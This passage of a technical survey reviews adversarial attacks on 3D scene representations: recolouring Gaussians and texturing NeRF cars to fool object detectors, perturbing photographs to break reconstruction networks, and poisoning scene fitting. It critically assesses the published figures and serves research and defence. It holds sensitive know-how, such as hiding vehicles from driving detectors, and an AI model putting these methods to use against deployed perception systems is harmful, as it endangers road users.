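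In this example, the red channel has h₀ = 2.84 and h₁ = −1.02, and the green and blue channels each have h₀ = 0.35 and h₁ = 0.41. The Gaussian is a strong red from the side, with red, green and blue values of about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the grey of a road from overhead, where all three are about 0.3.

The colour cannot switch abruptly. At a viewing angle 45 degrees above horizontal, the values are 0.45, 0.24 and 0.24, a muddy brown. The remaining coefficients sharpen the transition, because all 16 together can produce any cubic polynomial in the coordinates of **v**. If the red value falls as z³ instead of z, it is 0.74 instead of 0.55 at 30 degrees. Nearby views still show some of the overhead colour.

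### DAGGER

Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, published in June of that year, apply PGD to the Gaussians themselves. Their attack, DAGGER, requires the scene file and white-box access to the detector, but none of the photographs used to build the scene. One step is

$$\Theta_{t+1}=\Pi\big(\Theta_t+\eta\,\nabla_{\Theta}\,\ell(M(R(\mathcal G)),y)\big)$$

Θ contains the scene parameters the attacker chooses to change, 𝒢 is the set of Gaussians, R is the renderer, M is the detector, ℓ is its loss and y is the correct label. For a targeted attack, y is the target label and the step is reversed. The projection Π keeps the square root of the summed squared changes within ε, so a few coefficients can change a lot if the others change little.

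Hull and colleagues' method can change all 59 numbers that describe each Gaussian, but their experiments changed only the colour coefficients. They marked the Gaussians belonging to the target object and set the gradients of all others to zero. With ε = 5.0 and a step size of 0.91, the detector Faster R-CNN labelled a car as a person with more than 70% confidence after 11 steps. They also show the car detected as an elephant or a stop sign, and a stop sign detected as a television, a train or a bird.

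The budget of 5.0 is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of Gaussians in the car. Suppose the budget covers all the car's coefficients together, as the formula implies, and the attack spreads the change evenly. With 10,000 Gaussians, the colour of each could shift by at most about 8/255 in any one view. With 1,000, the limit would be about 26/255, which a person could easily notice.

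DAGGER shows that the gradients are usable and that a targeted attack needs few steps. The paper reports examples rather than success rates, so it gives little idea of how often such attacks succeed. It computes each attack for chosen viewpoints and does not test random recolouring of the same size for comparison.

### CLOAK

The same paper describes CLOAK, which hides a second appearance in the colour coefficients without using gradients from the detector. The attacker alters the photographs from some camera positions, then uses ordinary per-scene fitting to find coefficients that match both the altered and unaltered photographs.

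Hull and colleagues rendered a car in the modelling program Blender from 210 camera angles. The car looked normal from 110 angles, had a road texture from 80 overhead angles, and showed a stop sign from 20 angles behind it. The Gaussian car fitted to these renders reproduced all three appearances. In one illustration, a single Gaussian turns from green to grey as the camera rises. The detector YOLOv8 found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views and missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views.

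The 78 misses probably overstate the effect, because YOLOv8 is poor at finding even unaltered cars from above. In the group's later tests, YOLOv8's average precision on an unaltered car seen from overhead was 0.31, compared with 0.79 for the older YOLOv3. The CLOAK experiment has no unaltered overhead car for comparison.

### ComplicitSplat, an attack that never consults the detector

Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ComplicitSplat*, develop CLOAK into an attack on scenes that other people have already built. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and a revised version adds tests against a defence from 2026. The attacker downloads a scene file, renders it from many angles, and picks a range of directions from which the object should look different. An image generator, FLUX.2-dev, repaints about 25 renderings from that range according to a text prompt. The attacker then fine-tunes the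 scene to minimise

$$\alpha\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{chosen}}\mathcal L(I_\theta(c),\tilde x_c)+\beta\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{other}}\mathcal L(I_\theta(c),I_0(c))$$

Here c is a camera position, I_θ(c) is the current rendering, x̃_c is the repainted image, I₀(c) is the original rendering, and 𝓛 is the usual fitting loss. The first sum moves the chosen views towards the repainted images, and the second keeps the other views close to the original renderings. The weight α was between 10 and 25, with β = 1.

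ComplicitSplat's fine-tuning uses gradients through the renderer, but its loss does not include a detector. The attack is therefore black-box with respect to the detector, which it never queries. It takes about 36 minutes on one high-end graphics card.

The second sum hides the change. In a test that repainted a horse as a zebra, removing this sum let the stripes spread into views just outside the chosen range. The LPIPS difference from the original in those views was 0.363 without the sum and 0.065 with it.

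Hull and colleagues measured success only on views in which a detector had found the unaltered object, which avoids the problem with the CLOAK figures. The table gives the share of those views in which the attack made the detector fail.

| Detector | Car as grass | Car as road | Stop sign as clock | Stop sign as football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 42.9% | 11.1% | 48.0% | 19.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 64.7% | 31.1% | 48.3% | 40.0% |
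| YOLOv8 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 58.1% | 47.9% |
| YOLOv11 | 57.6% | 81.5% | 63.2% | 51.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 87.7% | 89.2% | 83.8% | 46.7% |
| DETR | 75.4% | 42.1% | 53.9% | 38.3% |
| All views pooled | 65.4% | 50.7% | 58.6% | 40.3% |

The rates for the car vary widely, and YOLOv8's 100% is based on only 50 views. Still, every detector missed a fair number of objects, even though the attacker knew nothing about the detectors.

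Some of these failures may not be mistakes by the detector. A person looking down at a car with the colour and texture of grass might miss it too. DAGGER exploits the detector's gradients, whereas ComplicitSplat changes what the picture shows from certain angles and hides the change from others.

It is also uncertain how much the attack depends on view-dependent colour. When Hull and colleagues allowed only one fixed colour per Gaussian, the grass camouflage worked about as well inside the chosen range, and Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 0.40 to 0.05 either way. They argue that the extra coefficients are needed for concealment. This is plausible, but they compared the two versions only on views inside the range. If the target view is from above, ordinary paint on a car's roof would already be hard to see from the ground.

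### Do direct edits leave visible artefacts?

Hull and colleagues criticise attacks that edit Gaussian parameters directly, because the results often have jagged blob boundaries and misaligned geometry. Their criticism is aimed at MPAM-3DGS, an earlier attack that changes the Gaussians' positions, sizes, rotations, colours and opacities to fool YOLOv5 and the classifier ResNet-101.

This criticism does not apply to the DAGGER experiments, which change only the colours. Every Gaussian keeps its position and shape, so the geometry cannot become misaligned. The recolouring may be conspicuous, but the DAGGER paper reports no image-similarity scores or human studies that would settle this.

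Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence on attacks that change geometry. Their *3DGAA* hides vehicles from detectors by optimising 14 numbers per Gaussian: the usual 11 for geometry and opacity, plus three for a colour that stays the same from every viewpoint. They report that optimising all of these directly often leaves isolated floating Gaussians and spatial jitter. One would expect this from the gradients, because moving a Gaussian towards a camera barely changes that camera's image. The detector's loss therefore does little to keep the Gaussian on the surface, and it may appear as a floating speck from the side.

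Zhang and colleagues remove Gaussians in sparse regions, smooth the sizes of neighbouring Gaussians, and penalise departures from the original shape. As printed, their rotation penalty has no effect, because it measures the length of a product of two unit quaternions, which is always 1. Their attack lowered the detector's mean average precision from 87.21% to 7.38%. Artefacts therefore seem to result from unconstrained geometry, and attackers can reduce them.

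### Adv3D and the car that hides other cars

Gradient attacks on radiance fields came earlier. In *Adv3D*, Li, Lian and Chen (2023) optimised a NeRF car that makes driving detectors miss the vehicles around it. The car comes from Lift3D, a network that generates NeRF objects from a texture code and a shape code, each a list of numbers. The colour at a point depends on the texture code, and the density depends on the shape code. The attack changes only the texture code, so the car keeps an ordinary car's shape.

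In each training step, the program places the car at a random position and angle on the road, renders it, and pastes it into a photograph from the driving dataset nuScenes. It then adjusts the texture code **z** to minimise

$$\mathbb E_{\mathbf b}\,\mathbb E_{\mathbf x}\big[-\log(1-P(I(\mathbf x,\mathbf b,\mathbf z)))\big]$$

where **x** is the photograph, **b** the car's pose, I the combined image and P the detector's confidence in its predicted boxes. Averaging over poses and photographs forces a single texture to work in many situations. A box with confidence 0.6 contributes 0.92 to the loss, and one with 0.4 contributes 0.51. The loss covers every box in the image, including the one around the adversarial car, so the attacker needs no labels.

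The survey by Hull and colleagues describes the victim as a LiDAR detector, but all six detectors in the paper use camera images. (PGD-Det is unrelated to projected gradient descent.) The table gives mean average precision on scenes not used for the optimisation.

| Detector | Original images | With adversarial car |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 0.298 | 0.127 |
| PGD-Det | 0.317 | 0.132 |
| DETR3D | 0.347 | 0.134 |
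| BEVDet | 0.308 | 0.133 |
| BEVFormer-Tiny | 0.252 | 0.122 |
| BEVFormer-Base | 0.417 | 0.238 |

Part of the drop comes from adding a car, regardless of its texture. When Li and colleagues pasted in a car with its normal texture, BEVDet's score fell from 0.307 to 0.234. The pasted car hides real ones, and detecting it counts as a false alarm because the dataset's labels don't include it. This accounts for about 42% of BEVDet's total drop, and the adversarial texture accounts for the rest. Restricting that texture to the front, side or rear of the car weakened the attack only slightly, with scores between 0.148 and 0.151.

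Training BEVDet on images of the adversarial car raised its score against that car from 0.132 to 0.181. Its score against a second car made in the same way was only 0.130, so the training helped against the first texture but not against the attack in general. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people can easily see the textures and that the lighting on the pasted car does not match the scene.

### AdvIRL and reinforcement learning

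Nguyen, Ergezer and Green (2024), in *AdvIRL*, published in December 2024, edit a NeRF without any gradient from the recogniser. They use Instant-NGP, a fast kind of NeRF with about 13 million parameters in their set-up. A reinforcement-learning program proposes a change to all of them at once, renders the altered scene from several viewpoints, and passes the images to CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels. It then receives a reward,

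$$R=\theta_0\,\text{Target}-\theta_1\,\text{True}-\theta_2\,\text{MSE}$$

where Target and True are CLIP's confidence in the wrong label and the correct one, and MSE is the mean squared difference from the original images. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation makes well-rewarded changes more likely. It uses gradients to train the program that proposes the changes, but none pass through CLIP or the renderer. The attacker needs full access to the scene and only the outputs of the recogniser.

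The published weights are θ₀ = 100, θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 0.00005. Because θ₁ is negative, the formula slightly rewards confidence in the correct label, which is presumably a mistake. The penalty for altering the image is also very weak. Even the largest possible error on the 0–255 scale would add only about 3.3 points to the penalty, which a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the target confidence could offset.

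In targeted attacks, CLIP labelled a truck as a cannon in 15 of 20 images, with confidence between 15% and 70%, and a horse as a triceratops in 8 of 20. Untargeted attacks made CLIP misclassify all 20 images of a train and all 20 of a horse. The targeted results are better evidence because random damage to a NeRF could also make a train unrecognisable. Nguyen and colleagues did not test random changes, and they note that the attack visibly altered the train's edges and lettering.

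Targeted attacks took two days on average. The attacker gets a single reward for each proposal, whereas one backward pass would give a derivative for each of the 13 million parameters. Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting future attacks to a smaller set of important parameters.

### Later camouflage attacks

Later work has extended the NeRF approach to people, and much of the research on vehicles has moved to Gaussians. *UV-Attack* (2025) uses a NeRF of a moving person to design clothing patterns meant to fool person detectors. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussians for vehicle camouflage because they render faster and look more realistic than NeRFs.

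View-dependent colour, which CLOAK exploits, causes problems for physical camouflage. In an earlier version of their attack, Lou and colleagues found that the optimisation gave the car different patterns for different viewpoints, which can't be painted on a real car. *R-PGA* therefore drops the spherical harmonics. It stores the surface's own colour, roughness and metallic quality for each Gaussian and computes the lighting separately, which also addresses the mismatch that Li and colleagues had described. The optimisation then concentrates on the viewing angles, distances and lighting under which the camouflage works worst. *R-PGA* lowered average precision by 6.56% more than the best competing method in digital tests and 6.12% more in physical ones.

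## How do small changes to photographs break networks that predict a scene?

Feed-forward reconstruction networks fail under small changes to their input photographs for much the same reason that classifiers do. An attacker can compute gradients from the rendered view back to the input pixels and use them to choose the changes. Attacks usually change each pixel value by at most 8/255, which is hard to see in a photograph but can ruin the rendered view.

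### NeRFool step by step

NeRFool, the attack by Fu and colleagues on generalisable NeRFs, starts from a few source views and one target view. As mentioned earlier, the network's own rendering from the clean source views stands in for the truth. The attack looks for perturbations that move the rendering as far as possible from this reference:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{\mathbf r}\big\lVert\hat C_{\text{adv}}(\mathbf r)-\hat C_{\text{clean}}(\mathbf r)\big\rVert^2$$

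Here δᵢ is the change to source view i, **r** runs over the rays of the target view, and Ĉ is the colour rendered with or without the changes.

The perturbations begin as random values between −ε and ε. If they began at zero, the attack would fail because the two renderings would be identical and the gradient of their squared difference would be zero. The attack takes 500 Adam steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and clips every value back to the range from −ε to ε after each step. At roughly 0.001 per step, a perturbation value needs about 30 steps to go from zero to the limit of 8/255, so it has plenty of time to reverse direction if the gradient changes sign.

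On the eight real scenes of the LLFF dataset, this produced the fall from 23.73 to 13.30 dB described earlier for IBRNet with four source views. Budgets larger than 8/255 lowered the average only a little further, to 11.99 dB at 16/255 and 11.51 dB at 32/255.

Two other generalisable NeRFs did somewhat better by PSNR. At 8/255, GNT fell from 23.66 to 14.28 dB and MVSNeRF from 23.24 to 16.57 dB. Fu and colleagues call MVSNeRF the most robust of the three and credit its accurate geometry. The ranking reverses under SSIM, which fell from 0.78 to 0.36 for MVSNeRF, from 0.80 to 0.50 for GNT and from 0.77 to 0.53 for IBRNet. LPIPS also rose most for MVSNeRF.

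### Corrupted density and corrupted colour

Perturbed photographs give the network wrong image features, which can corrupt the density or colour it predicts at each point, or both. To separate the two effects, Fu and colleagues rendered scenes with densities from the perturbed photographs and colours from the clean ones, then did the reverse.

For IBRNet, density was by far the weaker point. Over seven LLFF scenes, the average PSNR was 24.4 dB with everything clean, 23.1 dB with corrupted colours, 15.6 dB with corrupted densities and 13.1 dB with both. (These averages omit the scene "leaves", where the figure for corrupted colours is higher than the clean score and identical to that of another scene, so it is probably a misprint.)

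The earlier ray through haze, a red car door and a wall helps explain this. IBRNet colours each point on the ray by looking it up in the source views and blending the values it finds there. If the photographs agree on the colours, a change of 8/255 per pixel value can shift each blended colour, and therefore the rendered pixel, by only about 0.03. But if the attack makes the network predict zero density at the door, the wall shows through and the pixel's red value drops from 0.648 to 0.22.

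MVSNeRF predicts colours directly and so lacks this protection. It averaged 17.0 dB with corrupted densities and 17.5 dB with corrupted colours. Corrupting density did more harm in four scenes, and corrupting colour did more in the other four. The largest gap was in "room", an indoor scene with objects at many depths, where corrupted densities gave 15.85 dB and corrupted colours 19.75 dB. Corrupting colour did more harm in "fortress", which shows an object on a table. Fu and colleagues conclude that density is the more vulnerable part, especially in complex scenes. The evidence for this is strong for IBRNet but weak for MVSNeRF.

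### From one target view to many

A NeRFool perturbation has little effect on views other than the one it targets. When Fu and colleagues rendered other views from the same perturbed photographs, IBRNet averaged 23.36 dB, 0.37 dB below its clean score, and GNT averaged 21.92 dB, 1.74 dB below its own. They attribute this to the attack corrupting the network's predictions only at the limited set of 3D points that the targeted view's rays pass through.

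This would make the attack nearly useless, since whoever supplies the photographs can't know which view a user will ask for. An extended version, NeRFool+, therefore picks a new target view at every step. It chooses two known camera positions at random, places a virtual camera somewhere on the straight line between them, and interpolates its orientation by the same proportion. The clean photographs again provide the reference image.

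NeRFool+ also attacks depth. The rendered depth of a pixel is the rendering integral with distance in place of colour:

$$\hat D(\mathbf r)=\int_{t_0}^{t_1} T(t)\,\sigma(t)\,t\,dt$$

A pretrained network estimates the correct depth from the clean rendering, and the attack maximises the squared difference between this estimate and the rendered depth. If the haze, door and wall are 2, 5 and 8 metres away, the rendered depth is 5.2 metres. Without the door, it becomes 7.1 metres. Maximising the depth loss therefore favours the density errors that harm IBRNet most.

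With a perturbation budget of 8/255, NeRFool+ lowered the average PSNR over the LLFF scenes to 13.7 dB for IBRNet, 14.2 dB for GNT and 16.1 dB for MVSNeRF. Attacking a single view gave 13.3, 14.3 and 16.6 dB, so attacking many views at once is almost as effective. Views at the edge of the sampled range were harder to degrade. The depth loss helped there, lowering PSNR by a further 1.92 dB in the scene "fern".

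This comparison may slightly overstate how much better NeRFool+ transfers to new target views than the original attack. For NeRFool+, Fu and colleagues used the same four source photographs for every target. In the earlier tests, IBRNet and GNT by default used the photographs nearest to each target, so they could have used some different photographs for a new target view.

### Do more photographs make the network more vulnerable?

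Fu and colleagues argue that additional photographs help the attacker, because each one provides more pixels to alter. The table gives IBRNet's average PSNR in decibels before and after an attack at 8/255, with the fall in brackets.

| Source views | LLFF (real scenes) | NeRF Synthetic | DeepVoxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.73 → 13.30 (10.43) | 28.78 → 12.57 (16.21) | 32.90 → 12.91 (19.99) |
| 6 | 24.52 → 13.00 (11.52) | 29.18 → 14.58 (14.60) | 34.08 → 13.49 (20.59) |
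| 10 | 25.13 → 12.86 (12.27) | 30.00 → 10.56 (19.44) | 34.57 → 11.63 (22.94) |

The fall was larger with ten views than with four on all three datasets, but it did not grow steadily with the number of views. With six views, it was smaller than with four on the synthetic objects, and the attacked images were better than with four on both sets of objects.

Part of the larger fall with more views also comes from a better clean image. On LLFF, going from four views to ten increased the fall by 1.84 dB, but 1.40 dB of that came from the clean image improving. The attacked image was only 0.44 dB worse, and it scored better on SSIM and LPIPS. The attacker in these tests also alters every photograph, so ten views give the network more information but give the attacker two and a half times as many pixels to change. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

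### Altering only some of the photographs

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Generalizable Neural Radiance Fields*, Horváth and Józsa (2023) tested attackers who control only some of the source views. Their attack also goes further than NeRFool by trying to make IBRNet render a scene the attacker chooses. They rendered a view from clean photographs, edited it by hand to add, remove or reshape an object, and used the edited image as the target. The attack minimised the difference between the network's output and this target over the whole image, which also kept the unedited parts intact.

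The attack used 1,000 steps of the fast gradient sign method with momentum, which carries part of the previous gradients into each step. It could change each pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255, less than a third of NeRFool's usual limit. In the paper's examples, the attack altered a fern, removed orchids and added a non-existent object to a room.

They also tried patches, small squares in which the attacker can choose any pixel values. For ten source views, the table shows the average distance between the network's output and the edited target, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

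| Photographs altered | Small changes everywhere | Patch of 20 × 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Horváth and Józsa count a distance below 0.015 as a successful attack and one above 0.020 as a failure. By that rule, altering two photographs fails and altering four falls between the two thresholds, though they describe patches in four of ten photographs as generally successful. Untouched photographs protect the network, so extra views help defend it if they come from independent sources, but they add risk if the attacker supplies all of them.

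The distances are a rough guide to success. They average over the whole image, but the editing changed only a small part of it, so a low distance doesn't guarantee that the new object looks convincing. Each attack also targeted a single view. NeRFool's perturbations carried over badly to other views, so the object might well vanish when the camera moves.

The patches could affect distant parts of the rendered image, presumably because IBRNet's image encoder combines information from a wide area around each pixel. A sticker placed in a real scene might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test this. The patch stayed at the centre of every photograph, whereas a real sticker would move through the frame as the camera moved. Horváth and Józsa also optimised the patch separately for each photograph, so its colours could vary between them.

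### A budget for the whole photograph

All the attacks so far, apart from the patches, limit the change to each pixel value separately. In *Advancing Adversarial Robustness in GNeRFs* (2025), Meng, Manicke and colleagues proposed limiting the L2 norm of the change to the whole image instead, as DAGGER does for colour coefficients. Their attack, IL2-NeRF, combines eight loss terms for colour and density. They compared it with NeRFool on IBRNet and GNT.

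On LLFF, IL2-NeRF with ε = 256 reduced IBRNet's average PSNR to 12.23 dB, while NeRFool reduced it to 12.61 dB when allowed to change each pixel value by up to 8/255. With ε = 8, IL2-NeRF reduced it only to 21.92 dB. Meng and colleagues argue that even with their large values of ε, IL2-NeRF changes each pixel less than NeRFool does, because ε limits the change to the whole image rather than to each pixel value.

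If the limit works this way, IL2-NeRF would match NeRFool with perturbations almost 40 times smaller. A colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels has 1.44 million values. Changing each value by 8 levels out of 255 gives an L2 norm of 9,600, while a norm of 256 allows an average change of about 0.2 levels.

The last line of the published algorithm, however, clips each pixel value to between −ε and ε, which is the kind of limit NeRFool uses. With ε = 256 on a scale of 0 to 255, this limit has no effect. An earlier line adds the same positive number to every pixel value, which would only brighten the photograph. Meng and colleagues presumably ran different code, but their results don't show whether they did, because the L2 distances they report compare the network's output with real photographs and do not measure the size of the perturbation. The paper's useful contribution is the idea of a different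 budget, but its comparison with NeRFool can't show which attack does more damage for the same amount of change.

### Training the network on attacked photographs

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to a network's training data. Each training step runs an attack to search for a harmful perturbation, then trains the network to render the scene correctly despite it. Fu and colleagues tried this both when pretraining a network on many scenes and when fine-tuning it on one.

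Adversarial pretraining of GNT raised the PSNR under attack from 14.62 to 25.01 dB in the scene "fortress". It also lowered the PSNR on clean photographs by 0.40 to 2.18 dB across the four scenes tested.

Fine-tuning a pretrained network on a single scene normally improves the images it renders from clean photographs, but it also makes the attack more damaging. On the scene "flower", ordinary fine-tuning raised IBRNet's clean PSNR from 25.93 to 27.13 dB but lowered its PSNR under attack from 15.10 to 12.29 dB. Fu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Adversarial fine-tuning removed nearly all of the damage. On "fortress", IBRNet's PSNR under attack was 29.29 dB, compared with 12.71 dB after ordinary fine-tuning, while its clean PSNR was 30.01 dB instead of 30.64 dB. Averaged over all eight scenes, PSNR under attack rose from 12.6 to 25.4 dB and clean PSNR fell from 26.0 to 25.7 dB.

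Adversarial fine-tuning even improved GNT's clean images in seven of the eight scenes. Fu and colleagues write that it improved all eight, but "room" fell from 33.56 to 32.73 dB. They suggest that the perturbations act as extra training data and reduce overfitting.

The fine-tuning figures are impressive, but the defence needs trustworthy photographs of the scene the user wants to reconstruct, and a user who has those is in much less danger from altered ones. Fine-tuning for each scene also gives up the main advantage of a feed-forward network, which is that it works on a new scene immediately. Fu and colleagues tested the hardened networks only against NeRFool with the same budget, so NeRFool+, a larger budget, or an attack designed to defeat the defence might do more damage.

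### Networks that predict Gaussians

Researchers have since attacked networks that output Gaussians. In *Geometry Cloak* (2024), Song, Luo and colleagues attacked Triplane Gaussian Splatting, which builds an object from one photograph. The network first predicts a point cloud, then uses each point's position to look up the features from which it makes the Gaussians. Song and colleagues found the network's image features hard to disturb, so they used PGD to distort the point cloud instead. An error in the surface's position corrupts whatever the network computes afterwards, much as an error in density does in IBRNet.

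The attack was meant to protect the owner of a photograph, who adds the perturbation before publishing the image. Anyone who then feeds the image to the network should get a ruined object whose points spell out letters identifying the owner when seen from one chosen direction. To produce the letters, the attack minimises the Chamfer distance between them and the point cloud as seen from that direction.

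*AdvSplat*, by Qiao and colleagues, covers networks that reconstruct whole scenes from two photographs. DepthSplat needs to know the camera positions, while NoPoSplat and AnySplat do not. The white-box attack is ordinary PGD, with 50 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. It maximises

$$L=\mathrm{MSE}(I,I^{r})+0.05\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(I,I^{r})$$

where I is an input photograph and Iʳ is the network's rendering from the same camera position. The attack needs no target view. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels on two datasets of indoor and outdoor scenes.

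| Network | RE10K, clean | RE10K, attacked | DL3DV, clean | DL3DV, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 21.09 | 6.82 | 22.21 | 6.54 |
| NoPoSplat | 22.50 | 8.82 | 21.91 | 11.44 |
| AnySplat | 18.94 | 10.20 | 19.34 | 14.43 |

DepthSplat's scores are about as bad as they can reasonably get. Each pixel of a plain mid-grey rectangle differs from the matching pixel of any photograph by at most half the brightness scale, so the rectangle always scores at least 6.02 dB.

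The damage also appears in new views, although the loss is computed only on the two input views. This differs from NeRFool, probably because these networks derive their Gaussians from individual pixels of the photographs. Rendering the input views therefore uses nearly all the Gaussians, and a Gaussian with the wrong colour or opacity looks wrong from every viewpoint.

The figures for NoPoSplat and AnySplat need careful interpretation. These two networks choose their own coordinate system, and Qiao and colleagues found that the attack can shift it. The rendering then shows the scene from the wrong place, which lowers PSNR heavily even if the picture is otherwise intact.

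### Attacking a network whose weights are secret

Qiao and colleagues tested transfer on RE10K by attacking each of the three networks with perturbations computed on the other two. PSNR fell by 0.14 to 1.08 dB, compared with 8.7 to 14.3 dB in the white-box attacks. They conclude that transfer does not work well for these networks, and suggest that their different backbones and pretraining data are the cause.

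The LPIPS results are less clear-cut. In the table, higher values mean more damage, and the "transferred" column gives the result for the more harmful of the two other networks.

| Network | Clean | Transferred | Black-box, estimated gradient | Black-box, gradient-free | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 0.228 | 0.406 | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| NoPoSplat | 0.165 | 0.310 | 0.417 | 0.549 | 0.692 |
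| AnySplat | 0.271 | 0.454 | 0.588 | 0.561 | 0.658 |

For DepthSplat and AnySplat, a transferred attack increased LPIPS by nearly half as much as the white-box attack did. Some of this increase may come only from the network copying noise from the photographs into its rendering. The transfer experiment does not include a comparison with random noise of the same size, which would show how much of the increase this explains. The attacks ran plain PGD on one network at a time, without any of the techniques used to improve transfer, such as optimising against several networks at once.

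The black-box attacks query the victim network itself. They reduce the number of values to search by using the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG compression. The transform describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat tone to fine checks. The search changes only the weights of the nine coarsest patterns in each colour channel, so for two photographs of 256 by 256 pixels it adjusts 55,296 numbers instead of 393,216.

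One version of the attack estimates a gradient. It draws a random change **u** to the weights, has the network reconstruct the scene once with σ**u** added and once with it subtracted, and compares the losses. Averaged over M such pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2M\sigma}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(L_m^{+}-L_m^{-}\big)\,\mathbf u_m$$

where L⁺ and L⁻ are the two losses and σ sets the size of the trial changes. If a random change raises the loss when added and lowers it when subtracted, the estimate moves in that direction.

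With few samples, the estimate points mostly in random directions, and its alignment with the true gradient is roughly proportional to the square root of M divided by the number of unknowns. Keeping 9 of every 64 weights improves the alignment by a factor of about 2.7 but discards the part of the gradient in the finer patterns. The net effect is still better alignment if the nine coarse patterns hold more than about 14% of the gradient's squared length.

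The gradient-free version uses the evolution strategy CMA-ES. It draws 40 candidate perturbations from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the 20 that do the most damage, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards them. CMA-ES worked better than the estimated gradient on NoPoSplat and slightly worse on the other two networks. On DepthSplat, the estimated gradient did almost as much damage as the white-box attack.

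### How many queries does this take?

Qiao and colleagues ran their black-box attacks, which they describe as query-efficient, for 10,000 iterations. The version that estimates the gradient uses M = 40 pairs of samples per iteration, which requires 80 reconstructions, or 800,000 for a full run. Each reconstruction renders both input views, so attacking one pair of photographs takes 1.6 million rendered images. The gradient-free version needs half as many, and the white-box attack takes 50 steps.

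At a tenth of a second each, the larger figure of 800,000 reconstructions would take 22 hours. A commercial service charging one cent per reconstruction would cost the attacker $8,000, and the operator might well notice that many requests with nearly identical photographs. These estimates are for full runs, and an attacker could stop early once the loss levels off.

With the same number of samples, the low-frequency search settled at a higher loss than the same search over all pixel values. This shows that it uses its queries more efficiently, but not that the attack needs few queries.

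Qiao and colleagues imagine an attacker who uploads perturbed photographs for others to download and reconstruct. Their transfer results make this harder than it sounds. The attack optimises both photographs together for one network, so the victim would have to use that network, and probably the same pair of photographs. (Their test of different budgets, on one scene per dataset, contains a trap: PSNR rises at 16/255 in one case because the output turns white and so do many pixels of the scene.)

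### Attacks on VGGT

Newer networks predict the geometry of a scene along with its camera positions. The Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer (VGGT) takes a set of photographs and returns the camera positions, a depth map for each photograph and a point cloud, all in one pass. The paper on its successor, *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes such networks as often competitive with methods that optimise each scene separately. If these networks replace those methods, attacks that need only one differentiable pass will apply to many more systems.

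In August 2026, Song, Luo and colleagues, whose group also produced *Geometry Cloak*, published an attack on VGGT in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*. They accept that PGD works on VGGT but object that it has to start afresh for every scene. A universal perturbation, one fixed pattern added to every photograph, avoids this repetition but has little effect on VGGT. They suggest this is because a fixed pattern can't adapt to the geometry of different scenes.

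Their solution, MVAP-G, is a second network that looks at all the photographs of a scene and produces a perturbation for each in a single pass. Its attention layers compare patches within each photograph and across photographs, so that the perturbations can work together. During training, gradients flow back through VGGT into this generator, which learns to minimise

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{|\hat P|}\sum_{p\in\hat P}\lVert p\rVert$$

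where P̂ is the predicted point cloud. This is the average distance of the points from the origin, so the attack tries to shrink the whole scene to a single point. Additional terms penalise visible changes and values beyond the budget.

Changes in the shape, depth maps and camera positions measure the harm better than this loss, which can be low even when the scene is not distorted. If every point moved to a tenth of its original distance, the loss would fall by 90% but the shape would stay the same, and a user could recover the cloud by rescaling it.

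Song and colleagues first trained the generator on single photographs for 4 million iterations and then on groups of 2 to 10 photographs from seven datasets. Training took about 20 days on one graphics card. Once the generator is trained, the attacker can perturb new scenes in real time and no longer needs VGGT's gradients. This makes the method suitable for a moving camera, where an attacker has no time for hundreds of steps per scene.

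*Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers* (2025) reports that some of VGGT's layers give less weight to photographs that don't fit the geometry of the scene, although nobody trained the network to do this. Applying a fixed threshold to signals from these layers is enough to filter out stray photographs. The same filter might help a defender catch an attacker who alters one or two photographs so heavily that they no longer match the rest. It would probably be less useful against MVAP-G, which alters all the photographs together and leaves no clean majority for comparison.

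## How do poisoned photographs affect a scene fitted by optimisation?

Poisoned photographs can make a fitted scene several times larger and slower to build, and they can cause a classifier to mislabel its renderings. They are harder to compute than the attacks on feed-forward networks because the attacker has to predict how the whole fit will turn out. The changes also have to be consistent across photographs, since fitting tends to average out anything that appears in only one.

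### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Let x be the clean photographs, x′ the poisoned ones and θ the scene parameters. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}A\big(\theta^*(x')\big),\qquad \theta^*(x')=\arg\min_{\theta}L_{\text{fit}}(\theta,x')$$

The victim minimises L_fit, the mismatch between renderings and photographs. θ* is the resulting scene, and A measures the damage, such as the memory used or a classifier's error.

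By the chain rule, the gradient of A with respect to the photographs is the product of ∂A/∂θ* and ∂θ*/∂x′. A differentiable renderer can compute ∂A/∂θ* if the damage depends on a rendered image. But ∂θ*/∂x′ describes how the finished scene changes with every pixel of every photograph, and computing it exactly means differentiating through the whole fit. One million Gaussians take up about 236 MB, so storing every state of a 30,000-step fit would take about 7 terabytes. The steps that clone, split or delete Gaussians have no derivative. The attacker could instead refit the scene after each change to the photographs, but at 25 minutes per fit, 100 changes would take about 42 hours.

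In a very small example, the exact answer is easy to find. Suppose the scene is a single grey value, fitted by least squares to N photographs of the same spot. The best fit is the average of the photographs, so

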